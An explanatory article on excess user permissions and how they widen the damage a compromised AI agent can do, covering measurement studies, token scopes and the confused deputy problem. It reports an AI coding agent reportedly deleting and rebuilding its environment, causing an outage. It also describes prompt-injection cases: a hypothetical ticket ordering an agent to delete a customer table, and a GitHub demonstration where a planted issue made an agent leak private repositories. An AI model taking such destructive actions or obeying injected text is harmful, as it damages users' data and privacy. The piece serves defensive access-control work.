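# Excess user permissions and the damage a compromised AI agent can do

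## How employees come to hold more access than they need

Over-permissioning means holding access rights that one's job does not require. It is common in large organisations and has become an AI security concern because employees now give their access to software that acts on its own. For example, a customer-support worker may have an account that can delete every customer record in the company's database. She got that right years ago during a data clean-up, has never used it, and may not know she has it. Her employer then gives her an AI agent that signs in with her account to answer routine tickets. A ticket arrives containing an instruction for any software that reads it to empty the customer table. If the agent obeys, the database will carry out the command, because the account has permission to issue it and the access checks, working as designed, allow it.

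The example is invented, but a similar incident happened at Amazon in December 2025 without an attacker. Engineers had assigned some changes to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which reportedly decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. A long outage followed, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon told The Stack that the outage affected a single service and that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". It therefore blamed access control rather than AI autonomy. The two accounts are compatible, since the role's permissions allowed the agent to carry out its bad decision.

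### Terms

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading a folder or deleting rows from a table. Banks and auditors often call it an entitlement. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an organisation gives to everyone who does the same job. A credential is a password, key or access token that lets its holder exercise permissions. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Standing access is access that someone holds all the time, whether or not they are using it. The support worker's right to delete records is standing access because it still works after the clean-up.

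A permission is excess if its holder does not need it for the job. Lack of use only suggests that a permission is excess, since an engineer may go two years without using the permission to restore a backup and then need it urgently.

People judge excess access by the principle of least privilege. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also pointed out that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Because the principle covered programs from the start, it also applies to AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a stricter standard for agents, limiting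 access to what the current task needs and requiring explicit authorisation for anything wider. An agent should not simply inherit wider access from broad permissions assigned at deployment.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an AI agent as a large language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective, which chooses its own actions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a support ticket, and the agent follows them. A compromised agent is one that acts against its user's interest because of injected instructions, a stolen credential or its own bad judgement.

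Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share each project's code in a repository. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers whole repositories. The assistant then has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them on any repository open to the user. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. An attacker can use the surplus access. In one reported case, a malicious instruction in a public repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this.

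### How access builds up

A support worker can end up with permission to delete every customer record without anyone intending it. Her access builds up through a series of decisions, each of which makes sense to the person making it.

Excess access begins on an employee's first day. A large investment bank runs thousands of information systems, and no manager can list from memory what access a new hire will need in each. Sinclair, Smith and colleagues report in *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* that managers commonly ask for a copy of the access of the "most well-endowed person in the department". That person has usually been there for a while, so the new hire starts with all the permissions a senior colleague has collected over the years, including those left over from jobs the new hire has never done. The new hire's access may later be copied for someone else.

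Employees who are transferred or promoted get new permissions because they need them for the new work. The old ones stay unless someone thinks to remove them, and there is often a decent reason to keep them for a while. Sinclair and colleagues give an example of what they call a "toxic combination". An accounts clerk keeps the right to write cheques after a promotion so that he can help out at busy times. If his new post also lets him edit or delete the records of cheques written, he can steal money and get round the checks that should catch him. A manager who looks at the permissions one at a time may see nothing wrong, because each is defensible alone.

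Employees also gain access through projects. Oso sells authorisation software, and its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) describes organisations granting access to unblock a project, fix an issue or run a report, and never revoking it. People who need access to start a project will keep asking for it, but nobody presses to have it removed when the project ends. The support worker was given her right to delete for a clean-up and kept it after the clean-up was over.

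By this point someone needs to remove permissions, but it is often unclear who. Many banks and professional firms have a matrix structure, in which an employee answers to different managers for different projects. Sinclair and colleagues found that as data accumulate in these firms, questions such as who owns a file or who should approve access to it become common. The IT department can see that an employee has a permission but cannot tell when she stops needing it or whether it conflicts with her new duties. Her current manager might know what access the job requires but has probably never seen a list of her permissions. Where there is no credible manager, IT tends to grant whatever access people request.

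IT staff joked to the researchers that one could trace a person's career from the access they held. In *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reports that one of the researchers, Eric Johnson of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, could predict how long people had worked at large, formal organisations from how much access they had.

Some excess access comes from the way software is designed rather than from permissions accumulating over time. A trader may be able to see the holdings of other traders' clients because the application does not separate them from her own, and removing old permissions from her account will not change that. Schneier compares the problem to a filing cabinet, where it is much easier to give someone the whole cabinet than the particular files they need. In 2007 an employee of the British tax authority had to send auditors a couple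 of thousand sample records from a database of the country's children. Copying the entire database, with 25 million people in it, was easier than picking out the sample, so he posted discs containing all of it, and they were lost.

Designing access policies carefully at the start does not prevent excess access. Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (identity and access management), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, describes how these policies decay. Organisations spend heavily on modelling them well, but afterwards administrators make faulty changes, employees' responsibilities change while the rules stay the same, and new grants give too much access. If that is right, a one-off clean-up keeps access in order only for a while.

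### The Dartmouth field study

Much of this picture comes from Sinclair and colleagues at Dartmouth's computer science department and the Tuck School, who presented their work at a conference in Montreal in December 2007. They made several visits to retail and investment banks. Some of them also spent three weeks in the security group of one investment bank, and during that time visited security teams at other investment banks in New York. Through observation and interviews, they could see how people requested, granted and argued about access, which no database of permissions would have shown them. However, they did not collect a sample that could be used to estimate how common over-permissioning is.

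The researchers found an organisation with a vast number of permissions that changed constantly. It had thousands of applications, which defined and described permissions in different ways, and a single employee held hundreds of permissions. Over a few months, one business group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 changes to its organisational structure. In another group, 158 people changed positions within a few weeks. When roles change this often, the permissions people should have change before anyone has worked them out. The researchers thought this constant change was a bigger obstacle than the number of users and permissions.

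The researchers describe the host bank as highly progressive. Its security team had money, freedom and good relations with the business side, and had built tools for auditing access years before regulators asked for them. The bank's problems are therefore hard to blame on neglect, and a firm with fewer resources would probably do worse. But banks are unusually large, regulated and prone to change, and the fieldwork predates most of today's cloud software. Employees elsewhere surely accumulate excess access in the same ways, though it may not be on the same scale.

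A figure from the study about the users of particular data stores has since been repeated as a finding about employees in general. The researchers wrote that people had cited examples to them in which 50 to 90% of the individuals with access to a particular data store also kept legacy access to information they no longer needed. The researchers were reporting what practitioners said and did not measure it themselves. The paper does not say how many data stores the examples came from or how anyone decided that the access was no longer needed. People are also more likely to mention bad cases than dull ones. Schneier's essay presents the range as Johnson's estimate of how many employees in large organisations have too much access. *A Longer Leash*, a Tuck School of Business article about Johnson's later research, says that a 2008 study of an investment bank "found" the same range. The original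 sentence supports the more modest conclusion that bankers who dealt with access every day regarded leftover access as normal and could name places where most users had it.

### Why organisations put up with it

People notice a missing permission within minutes, because someone cannot open a file while a client is waiting, and the person responsible gets an angry call. An extra permission usually does no visible harm. It may play a part in a breach years later, or it may never matter. An administrator who removes it gets no thanks if nothing happens, but is blamed if somebody turns out to have needed it. Granting generous access is therefore the sensible choice for nearly everyone involved. Johnson told the Tuck School that the industry aspires to least access, but that "in reality it's broken everywhere".

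Some organisations grant broad access for a stronger reason than convenience. They consider excess access less harmful than wrongly refusing someone who needs it. Sinclair and Smith report in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* that several medical institutions let every clinician see every patient's data, because working out who needed what was too complex and a wrong refusal could be fatal. A power industry professional told Sinclair and Smith that anyone in the control room can do anything, because in an emergency there would be no time to obtain the right authorisation.

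Withholding access is also less safe than it looks. Sinclair and Smith found that people who lack the permissions they need for their work share passwords, or copy data out of the approved system into spreadsheets and emails. People then still have excess access, but the organisation cannot see or revoke it. Someone who borrows a colleague's password to get one report can do everything that account allows.

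Organisations had no practical way to fit access to each piece of work, because employees move between tasks all day and rarely write down what the next one is. They settled for roles, which cover everything a job might call for, and accepted that most of that access would go unused at any given moment. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, calls this a compromise made for people and observes that many enterprises have carried it over to agents unchanged. These agents receive a fixed set of credentials at deployment, covering everything the employee's role might ever need.

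### Idle access in the hands of an agent

The compromise assumes that people will mostly leave alone what they do not need. Oso writes, "Humans move slowly enough that the gap is tolerable," but adds that agents remove that constraint, which gives reason to doubt the assumption now.

Slowness is only part of what restrains people. Many of the bank employees in the Dartmouth study may not have known what their accounts could do, which would have kept them from deliberately misusing those permissions. An employee who discovered that she could delete the customer table would understand what deleting it meant and expect to lose her job for it. An agent may lack some or all of these restraints. It can read a list of its tools in an instant and call them far faster than a person could, and it may mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. Parkinson and colleagues remark that an agent has no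 fear of audit. Microsoft (2026) adds that an agent can work across several systems in a single workflow, so one wrong permission may do more harm than it would in a traditional automated account.

The argument is plausible, but people are not as well behaved as it implies. Schneier mentions employees who looked up medical, tax, passport and police records for private reasons, using access their employers had given them. Amazon responded to the reports about Kiro by saying that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". That is true, but the important question is whether an agent uses permissions its task does not call for more often than an employee with the same account would. Oso's figures on idle permissions do not settle this, because they describe only what people did with their access.

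## Measuring how much access goes unused

The usual way to measure idle access is to compare the permissions people exercised with the permissions they held:

unused share = 1 − (permissions exercised ÷ permissions granted)

An employee who holds 40 permissions and uses 10 of them in three months has an unused share of 75%. This share depends on what researchers count as a permission, how long they track use, and whose accounts they include. Published figures for unused or unneeded access range from about 23% to more than 99%, partly because researchers made these choices differently.

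### Choosing what to count

Suppose the support worker's employer gave her access to customer records with a single line containing a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every operation. The software offers four operations on a record (view, edit, export and delete), and the database holds 500 records. Over 90 days, she views 20 of them and does nothing else.

| Counting rule | Granted | Exercised | Unused share |
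|---|---|---|---|
| The wildcard line is one permission | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Each operation on customer records is one permission | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| Each operation on each record is one permission | 2,000 | 20 | 99% |

The arithmetic is right in every row. Counting the wildcard as one permission hides her right to delete. Counting every record separately gives an unused share near 100% for almost anyone who works with a large database, and her employer could do little to lower it because nobody knows which customers will call next week. Counting by operation is the most useful for deciding what to remove, but her right to view then counts as fully used whether it covers 20 records or 20 million.

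Oso deals with this by reporting two numbers. "Permission usage" counts operations on a type of resource, so someone who can read documents has fully used that permission after reading one. "Resource access" counts the individual records people touched, so a team that opens 10 of 500 sales opportunities has accessed 2% of them. An unused share could be based on either number, so it helps to check which one before quoting it.

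Wildcards matter most in cloud computing, where the lists of operations are very long. In *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, Parisel (2025) wrote a program that expands any wildcard into the operations it allows, using an official catalogue of 15,481 operations in Microsoft's Azure cloud. For about half of the operations, he found non-obvious wildcards that also allow operations in a different service, so an administrator who writes one may not know everything it grants.

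The counting rule probably explains some large differences between vendors' figures. Veza, which sells identity-security software, reports an average of 96,000 entitlements per identity, while Oso's totals work out to 1,500 permissions per worker. The two companies studied different customers, and Veza may have included more kinds of account, but it is hard to believe that Veza's customers grant 64 times as much access.

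### Choosing the period and the accounts

Most studies cover 90 days of activity. If the support worker exports customer records for the auditors every December, a 90-day count ending in September will miss that export and give her an unused share of 75%, while a full-year count will give 50%. Shorter periods miss even more occasional work. Okta's *A framework for reining in admin access* (2024) advises companies to revoke administrator rights from anyone who has done no administrative work for 45 days, which would include someone who does such work only once a quarter.

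A longer period has its own drawback, because it counts finished work. Her data clean-up would make the right to delete look used for a year after she finished it. Running both counts is useful because the short one shows which permissions people use now, and the long one shows which of the others they may need again.

Accounts that nobody opens can dominate the result. Imagine that the support worker has nine colleagues with the same four permissions, none of whom opened the customer software in those 90 days. The team holds 40 permissions and exercised one, so its unused share is 97.5%. Among people who use the software it is 75%. The overall figure combines two things:

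used share = (share of permissions held by active accounts) × (used share among active accounts)

For this team that is 10% × 25% = 2.5%. Keeping the two factors separate is useful because they call for different work. The employer can close nine accounts without studying anyone's job, but has to understand the tenth person's work before trimming her access.

Averages can also mislead, because the result depends on how they are calculated. If one employee uses 5 of her 10 permissions and an administrator uses 5 of his 990, the unused share is 99% when their permissions are pooled, but about 75% when their individual shares are averaged. Pooling gives more weight to users who hold more permissions, so the 99% mostly reflects the administrator.

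### The Oso and Cyera study

In March 2026 Oso and Cyera, a data-security company, published joint research on 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions. Over 90 days the workers used 4% of their permissions and accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. Thirty-one per cent of the workers could modify or delete sensitive data. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, adds in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that 13% could export it.

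Neray openly says he hoped to use the study's numbers to persuade customers to tighten their systems. He had also told his team that he would shave his head if business software turned out not to be grossly over-permissioned. Oso sells a product for limiting what agents may do, and Cyera sells one for controlling which data AI can reach, so both companies benefit from a finding that a large share of access goes unused. This interest doesn't invalidate the count, but their explanation of it needs close scrutiny.

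Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains the 96% in terms of people. It says that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers take any action over the 90 days, and the other 96 never open the system. The four who do act use 17% of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, workers would then have used 4% of 17%, or about 0.7%, leaving 99.3% unused, not 96%. The full report prints the 4% of permissions used, the 4% of workers active and the 17% side by side without connecting them.

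One way all three numbers could be true is that active workers hold many more permissions than inactive ones. For 17% of their permissions to make up 4% of the total, active workers would need to hold about 24% of all permissions, or roughly seven times as many each as their inactive colleagues. Something like this could happen, since administrators hold many permissions and log in often. Veza's figures show a similar pattern: 38% of accounts were dormant, but inactive users held only 16.5% of permissions. If the dormant accounts are those of the inactive users, active accounts held about three times as many permissions each, well below seven times.

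The other explanation depends on Cyera's phrase "in most enterprise applications". Perhaps 4 in 100 people act in a typical application, while nearly everyone acts in a few central ones, such as email or the customer database, which raises the total. That is the natural reading of the phrase, but the companies have not explained how they averaged across people and applications. Somebody may also have confused one 4% figure with the other while writing up the results.

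The 17% matters more than the 4% to someone about to deploy an agent. An employee who connects an agent to an application probably uses that application herself, so the best guess from this study is that 83% of her permissions there are idle. The 96% idle figure becomes relevant if the agent can also sign in to all the applications she has never opened.

Cyera also makes a smaller error. It says that 13% of workers can reach regulated data, such as financial and health records, and that 31% can modify or delete "it", which is impossible because workers can't change data they can't reach. Oso's version makes sense because it applies the 31% to sensitive data in general.

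Neither company claims that the sample is representative, and nobody has yet run the same count on ordinary companies. In Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), Neray concludes that the gap at the average enterprise is "almost certainly worse", because the organisations in the sample already invest in access and data security. That may be true, but companies with sophisticated authorisation systems also tend to divide access into more separate permissions, which raises the unused share without giving anyone more power.

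The study also shows why the share of permissions that go unused is a poor measure of danger on its own. In Salesforce, a widely used customer database, the Modify All Data permission lets its holder read, change and delete every record, regardless of the normal sharing rules. It counts the same as permission to create a report. Someone who uses 24 of 25 permissions has an unused share of only 4%, but the unused one could be Modify All Data. Many of the organisations limited administrator access to about 5% of users, but some had given it to nearly 30%.

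### Microsoft's cloud reports

Microsoft began publishing figures on how permissions are used in cloud infrastructure in 2021, though Oso later wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had examined how people use permissions in production. Microsoft's reports cover "identities", which include the accounts of both people and programs (workload identities).

Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions granted to them. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 assessments, found that 1% of granted permissions were used and that over 60% of identities had used none of theirs in 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* used 2023 data on 209 million identities and found that 2% of granted permissions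 were used, or 3% for workload identities alone.

These numbers can't be read as a trend, because the 2021 figure measures how many identities fell below a threshold, the later ones measure a share of permissions, and the set of customers changed each time.

Inactive accounts do little to explain the 1% figure. If active and inactive identities held equal numbers of permissions, the active 40% would still have used only about 2.5% of theirs. Administrator rights probably explain much more. Microsoft found that over half of all identities had access to every permission and every resource, and the big cloud platforms together offered more than 40,000 permissions. An engineer with full rights could perform 400 different operations in three months, an unusually wide range of work, and still use only about 1% of her permissions. So the figure largely reflects how freely companies grant full administrator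 rights and how many permissions the platforms offer. An engineer's unused share also rises when the cloud provider adds new features, even if her account stays the same.

The 2024 report also has inconsistencies. At one point Microsoft writes that identities used only 2% of "the 51,000 permissions granted", which would mean that nobody used 98% of the operations in the catalogue. Elsewhere it applies the 2% to the permissions that identities held, which is far more plausible. It also says there are ten workload identities for every human one, but its own totals of 174.3 million and 34.5 million give a ratio of about five to one. The reports are good evidence that cloud accounts use a very small part of their access, but the difference between 1% and 2% isn't meaningful.

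All three reports promote Microsoft's own product by recommending the permissions-management software that supplied the data. Microsoft first sold this software as CloudKnox and later as Microsoft Entra Permissions Management, then retired it on 1 November 2025 (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*). Some of its features remain available in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, but the series of permission figures appears to have ended with the 2024 edition.

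### Programs whose needs are in their code

Usage records show what someone did, but researchers can only guess from them what access the person needed. They can judge a program's needs better because its code sets out which operations it may call.

In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) of the University of Massachusetts Amherst used this to study serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Each function has permissions to use other services, such as storage. The researchers analysed 789 open-source applications from GitHub that run on Amazon's cloud. Their tool, PrivLess, finds every call a function makes to a cloud service, looks up the permission each call requires and compares the results with the permissions the developer granted.

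After expanding the wildcards, they counted 538,390 permissions granted and 1,896 required, so the applications needed less than 0.4% of what they had. The mean application held 683 permissions and needed 2.4. The median application held 9 and needed 1. (The paper's introduction gives different means, 418.75 and 1.55, but the totals support the larger ones.)

The mean is far above the median because of wildcards. Only 184 of the applications used them to grant operations, but those applications held an average of 2,878 permissions each and together accounted for about 98% of all the permissions in the study. One application had 570 permissions, 517 of them from a single wildcard for a deployment service. The other 605 applications held an average of about 15 permissions each, 62% of which were unnecessary according to PrivLess. Replacing the wildcards in the 184 applications would remove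 nearly all the excess permissions, but the typical application would still have a handful too many.

A few excess permissions can be enough to do harm. Twelve applications held permissions they didn't need, which an attacker could use to switch off logs or delete alarms.

PrivLess counts a permission once for every function that holds it, which can raise the measured surplus. One application has five functions, which create, list, get, update and delete tasks. All five share a policy with six permissions, and each function needs only one. PrivLess therefore counts 30 permissions granted and 5 required, a surplus of 83%. But if the functions each need a different permission, as their names suggest, the application as a whole needs five of its six, and the surplus is 17%. Similarly, an employee may need nearly all of her access over a month but very little of it for a single ticket.

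PrivLess can both overstate and understate surplus permissions. It misses calls that a program makes through some third-party libraries, so it may classify a needed permission as surplus. One function stopped working for this reason when the researchers tested the reduced permissions on 31 functions from four applications. PrivLess found surplus permissions in only 47.7% of all applications, and in only 59.2% of those with wildcards. The other 41% of applications with wildcards seem unlikely to have needed everything their wildcards allowed, so the true proportion with surplus permissions is probably higher.

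Studies of GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows to test and publish code, show again how much the result depends on the definition of "overprivileged". A workflow contains jobs, a job contains steps, and all the steps in a job share one access token. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2026) examined 12,915 jobs and classed 46.3% as overprivileged, meaning that at least one step held a permission that only another step needed. The researchers then ran 39 of the flagged jobs, and 38 had steps with permissions they did not use. When they left out permission to read things that are public anyway, the number fell to 14. They also cite an earlier finding that 99.8% of workflows were overprivileged, which counted workflows that had write access as well as read access.

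Default settings are part of the cause of unused access. If a developer specifies no permissions for a workflow, GitHub applies the repository's default, which can include the right to change most things in the repository. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) examined 27,863 workflow files from 7,668 projects and found that permissions were one of the main areas in which developers departed from recommended practice.

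These percentages do not apply to employees, because no tool can read their duties from source code. But the causes are similar. Developers write a wildcard or accept a default, and managers copy a colleague's access, because it works immediately and finding out what is necessary takes time.

### Unused and excess permissions

Many unused permissions are also excess, but people who treat a measurement of use as a measurement of need will make two kinds of mistake.

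A measure of unused access will include permissions that people need but rarely exercise, such as the right to restore a backup. Cyera says that access no one exercises can be revoked "without anyone noticing". That is probably true of most accounts that nobody has ever opened, but someone who needs to restore a backup in an emergency will notice if they no longer can. Oso makes a similar leap when it concludes, from workers touching 9% of sensitive data, that they have ten times the access they need. A support worker might open only 20 of 500 customer records, but any of the other 480 customers could have called.

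A measure of unused access will also leave out permissions that people use but should not have. An employee who looks up her neighbours' tax records is using her access, so her searches lower her unused share.

*CreepScope* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, distinguishes between the permissions someone explicitly granted to an agent, those the agent can reach through its active credentials, those it exercises and those it needs. It defines excess as the permissions the agent can reach but does not need, whether or not it exercises them. It also separates what the agent needs for its current step from what it will need for the rest of its work. By these definitions, the support worker's right to export is excess in March but not for the year as a whole.

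The definitions work well in a simulator, where the researchers know every step in advance. In a company, somebody who knows the job has to judge what access it requires, and these judgements produce much lower figures than the usage data. One group of experts, whose estimates are also discussed under access reviews, judged 22.8% of permissions to be excessive. The 50 to 90% that bankers mentioned to the Dartmouth researchers is the share of people with leftover access, not the share of permissions.

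### Measuring one organisation

An organisation can make a reasonable estimate from its own records in a few weeks. It should start with the applications it plans to connect to agents.

1. List every account in those applications and the permissions it holds, including those that come from roles and groups. Expand the wildcards, and count each operation on each type of resource as one permission. Keep the list of operations fixed, so that next year's figure is comparable.
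2. Collect the activity logs for the past 90 days, and for the past 13 months if they exist, so as to include annual work. Check first that the logs record reading as well as changing, because a permission whose use leaves no trace will look idle. Moazen and colleagues found that GitHub's own monitoring tool missed jobs that published packages, since it did not cover the address to which they sent them.
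3. Report the share of accounts with no activity separately. Then calculate the unused share for each active account, and give the median as well as the pooled figure.
4. For sensitive data, also report how many of the records within reach people opened.
5. Pick out the unused permissions that allow someone to delete, modify or export data, and ask the person responsible for each whether the job requires it.
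6. Draw a random sample of perhaps 100 of the other unused permissions and ask the same question. If managers can defend 30 of them, about 70% of that group is excess, give or take nine percentage points for the size of the sample.

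## Which of a person's permissions reach the agent

An employee's unused permissions make an agent more dangerous only if the agent can use them. That depends mainly on which account the agent uses to sign in to other systems. The account may belong to the person talking to the agent, the person who built it, or the agent itself, or it may be shared by a group of programs. An organisation that doesn't check which account its agents use may remove permissions that the agents never use.

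### The user's own token

In the simplest arrangement, the agent acts in its user's name. The support worker signs in to the customer software and approves the agent's request for access. The software then issues the agent a token with a scope, which is a list of what the token allows. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* gives the usual rule, which is that a token can do only what its owner's permissions and its scope both allow.

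The agent therefore inherits the user's excess permissions, but only those within the scope. If the scope covers only viewing and editing, the agent cannot use the support worker's forgotten right to delete customer records. If it covers everything she can do, the agent can delete them too. Removing unneeded rights from her account also removes them from the agent.

### The builder's credentials

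Microsoft Copilot Studio lets employees build agents and share them with colleagues. The builder, whom Microsoft calls the "maker", connects the agent to other services and chooses whose account each connection uses. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent with maker-provided credentials uses the maker's account no matter who is talking to it. A user may then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker has permission for.

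In this case, the agent inherits its maker's excess permissions. If a database administrator builds the agent that answers support tickets, removing a support worker's right to delete would not restrict the agent, because it never uses the support worker's account.

People have understandable reasons for building agents this way. Duffy (2026), writing on a Microsoft forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, through an agent that used Duffy's read-only access. That may be harmless if the colleagues are entitled to see whatever the agent returns. Microsoft warns that agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail without maker credentials, because every tool call would then need a live user to sign in.

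It is less clear how often makers choose this setting deliberately. TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* quotes Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, as saying that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials. Microsoft says it enables both options by default, which lets a maker pick either but doesn't establish which one a tool starts with. Duffy had to switch the ServiceNow tool to maker-provided credentials, so at least that tool started on the other setting. An administrator would do better to check each tool than to rely on a general statement about the default.

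A walkthrough by Pentyala (2025) shows that the product warns makers at publication that anyone who receives the agent "can use the original author's credentials". Administrators can also block maker credentials. According to a Microsoft notice that itelio republished, this control was due for general release on 25 August 2026 and is off by default. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it was also developing a check that would stop people from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials.

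### Shared accounts, stray credentials and the agent's own identity

A service account belongs to software rather than to a person. When several programs share one, it needs enough permissions for all of them. If a company's billing, reporting and backup programs use the same account, an agent that signs in with it can change invoices and copy the whole database. These excess permissions belong to the account rather than to any employee, so they won't appear in a count of employees' permissions.

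An agent that runs on an employee's computer may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. Programmers often keep tokens in files or in environment variables, which are settings that programs on the computer can read. GitHub (2026) suggests both places for the token that its agent tools need, and notes that some applications require people to write the token into a configuration file. It advises users to restrict who can open such files, which keeps out other people's accounts but not an agent that runs under the employee's own account. That agent can use every credential it can read, including those for systems that nobody connected it to.

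A browser can give an agent a user's access in the same way, because it keeps the user logged in. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but in an ordinary logged-in browser it can also reach the rest of GitLab and whatever else the user can access through that browser.

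Finally, an agent can have its own identity, with permissions chosen by an administrator. It then doesn't automatically inherit any user's excess permissions, although it will have many if the administrator copies an employee's role. A later section examines narrowing these permissions as a remedy. A separate identity may also let users do things through the agent that they are not permitted to do themselves.

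### How the layers combine

Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the set of operations on resources that it can cause at a given moment. This includes anything it can do through a credential or tool server within its reach. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent and carries out the agent's calls.

For one route from the agent to another system, the calculation is:

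authority through a route = (account's permissions) ∩ (token's scope) ∩ (operations the tools offer)

The symbol ∩ means that only operations on all three lists remain. Suppose the support worker's account can view, edit, export and delete customer records. Her token allows viewing, editing and deleting, and the agent's tools offer viewing, editing and exporting. The agent can view and edit records, but it can't export them because the token doesn't allow it, and it can't delete them because it has no tool for deleting.

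This works only if every layer enforces its list. A list of tools often just tells the agent which tools it has, without blocking other actions. If the agent can also run commands and read the token from a file, it can bypass the tools, contact the customer software directly and delete records, since both the account and the token permit it.

An agent with several routes can do everything that any of them allows. For example, the same agent might also have a reporting tool that sends database queries through a tool server. The server signs in with its own administrator account and accepts any query. Neither the support worker's account nor her token limits what the agent can do through this tool, so the agent can delete the customer table even if her employer has removed her right to delete.

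Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that acts for someone else but uses its own authority, and it is confused in that it fails to check whether that person may have what they asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) connects the problem to the number of parties in a single agent action. One party requests the task, another chooses the action, a third holds the credentials and a fourth receives the request. The receiving system may get a valid credential and have no way to detect that the person who started the process lacks the right.

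The tool server can prevent this by checking the user's permissions before it acts, so those permissions again limit what the agent can do. But that check doesn't protect against prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as another form of the confused deputy problem, in which whoever wrote the malicious text acts with the user's authority. If the support worker is allowed to delete the table, the check will pass, even though the instruction came from a stranger's ticket.

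### The GitHub token, worked through

GitHub's tool server suits the calculation because GitHub publishes which tools it has and the scope each one requires. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the earlier example, an agent summarised one repository's issues using a classic personal access token, an older type of GitHub token, with the "repo" scope.

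A classic GitHub token reaches all of the user's personal repositories and all the organisation repositories she can access. Its scopes limit what it can do. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the "repo" scope gives full read and write access to code in public and private repositories. It also covers repository invitations, collaborators and some organisation resources, such as team memberships. GitHub lists no classic scope that gives read access to private code without write access.

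The last layer is the tools. The June 2026 version of the server has 41 in its default set, and 16 of them can write. Six of those create or change repositories and their files, three work on issues, and seven work on pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. The "repo" scope is enough for 39 of the 41 tools, including all 16 that can write. The other two look up teams and need an extra scope.

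The summary task needs only the tools for listing and reading issues. Fifteen of the writing tools act on existing repositories. If the user can write to 50 repositories, the agent has 750 combinations of a writing tool and a repository, none of which the task needs.

The leak of private repositories mentioned earlier was a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025. Its report, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), describes a test account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, so the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus, Anthropic's newest model at the time, to look at the open issues. The agent put private material, including the account holder's salary and plans to move abroad, into a public pull request.

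The attack required the model to follow the planted instructions and the token to allow both reading private repositories and writing to a public one. Only following the instructions was a failure of the model. A read-only token limited to the public repository would have prevented the private reads and the public write, although the model could still have written a misleading summary or misused any other tools it had.

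The application asked users to confirm each tool call by default, which might have stopped the attack, but Invariant Labs points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company also says GitHub could not fix the problem by repairing the server's code, since every tool worked as intended. It recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but considers token permissions too rigid and promotes its own product for enforcing limits while the agent works. This argument helps sell the product, but it has some basis because the next task may well need a different repository.

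GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can be limited to chosen repositories and particular operations, such as reading issues. They still let the agent read every public repository on GitHub, which reveals no secrets but exposes it to more text written by strangers. GitHub recommends these tokens but says there are things they can't yet be used for, such as accessing several organisations at once or contributing to a public repository where the user isn't a member. Some programmers therefore have a practical reason to keep a classic token.

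A classic token can use the narrower "public_repo" scope, which excludes private repositories and would have prevented this leak. But GitHub names "repo" as the required scope even for the tool that lists issues, so someone who follows the instructions will grant more access than the task needs.

The tools an agent can see don't reliably show what it is allowed to do. GitHub's server hides tools that a classic token can't use, but it shows every tool to an agent with a fine-grained token and relies on GitHub to refuse calls the token doesn't permit (GitHub, 2026). An agent with a read-only fine-grained token may therefore appear more powerful than one with a broad classic token. The server also has a read-only mode that removes tools that can make changes. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, this mode would have blocked the pull request but left the private repositories readable.

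### How common each arrangement is

The most detailed figures come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how respondents' organisations identify an agent when it acts:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
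| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
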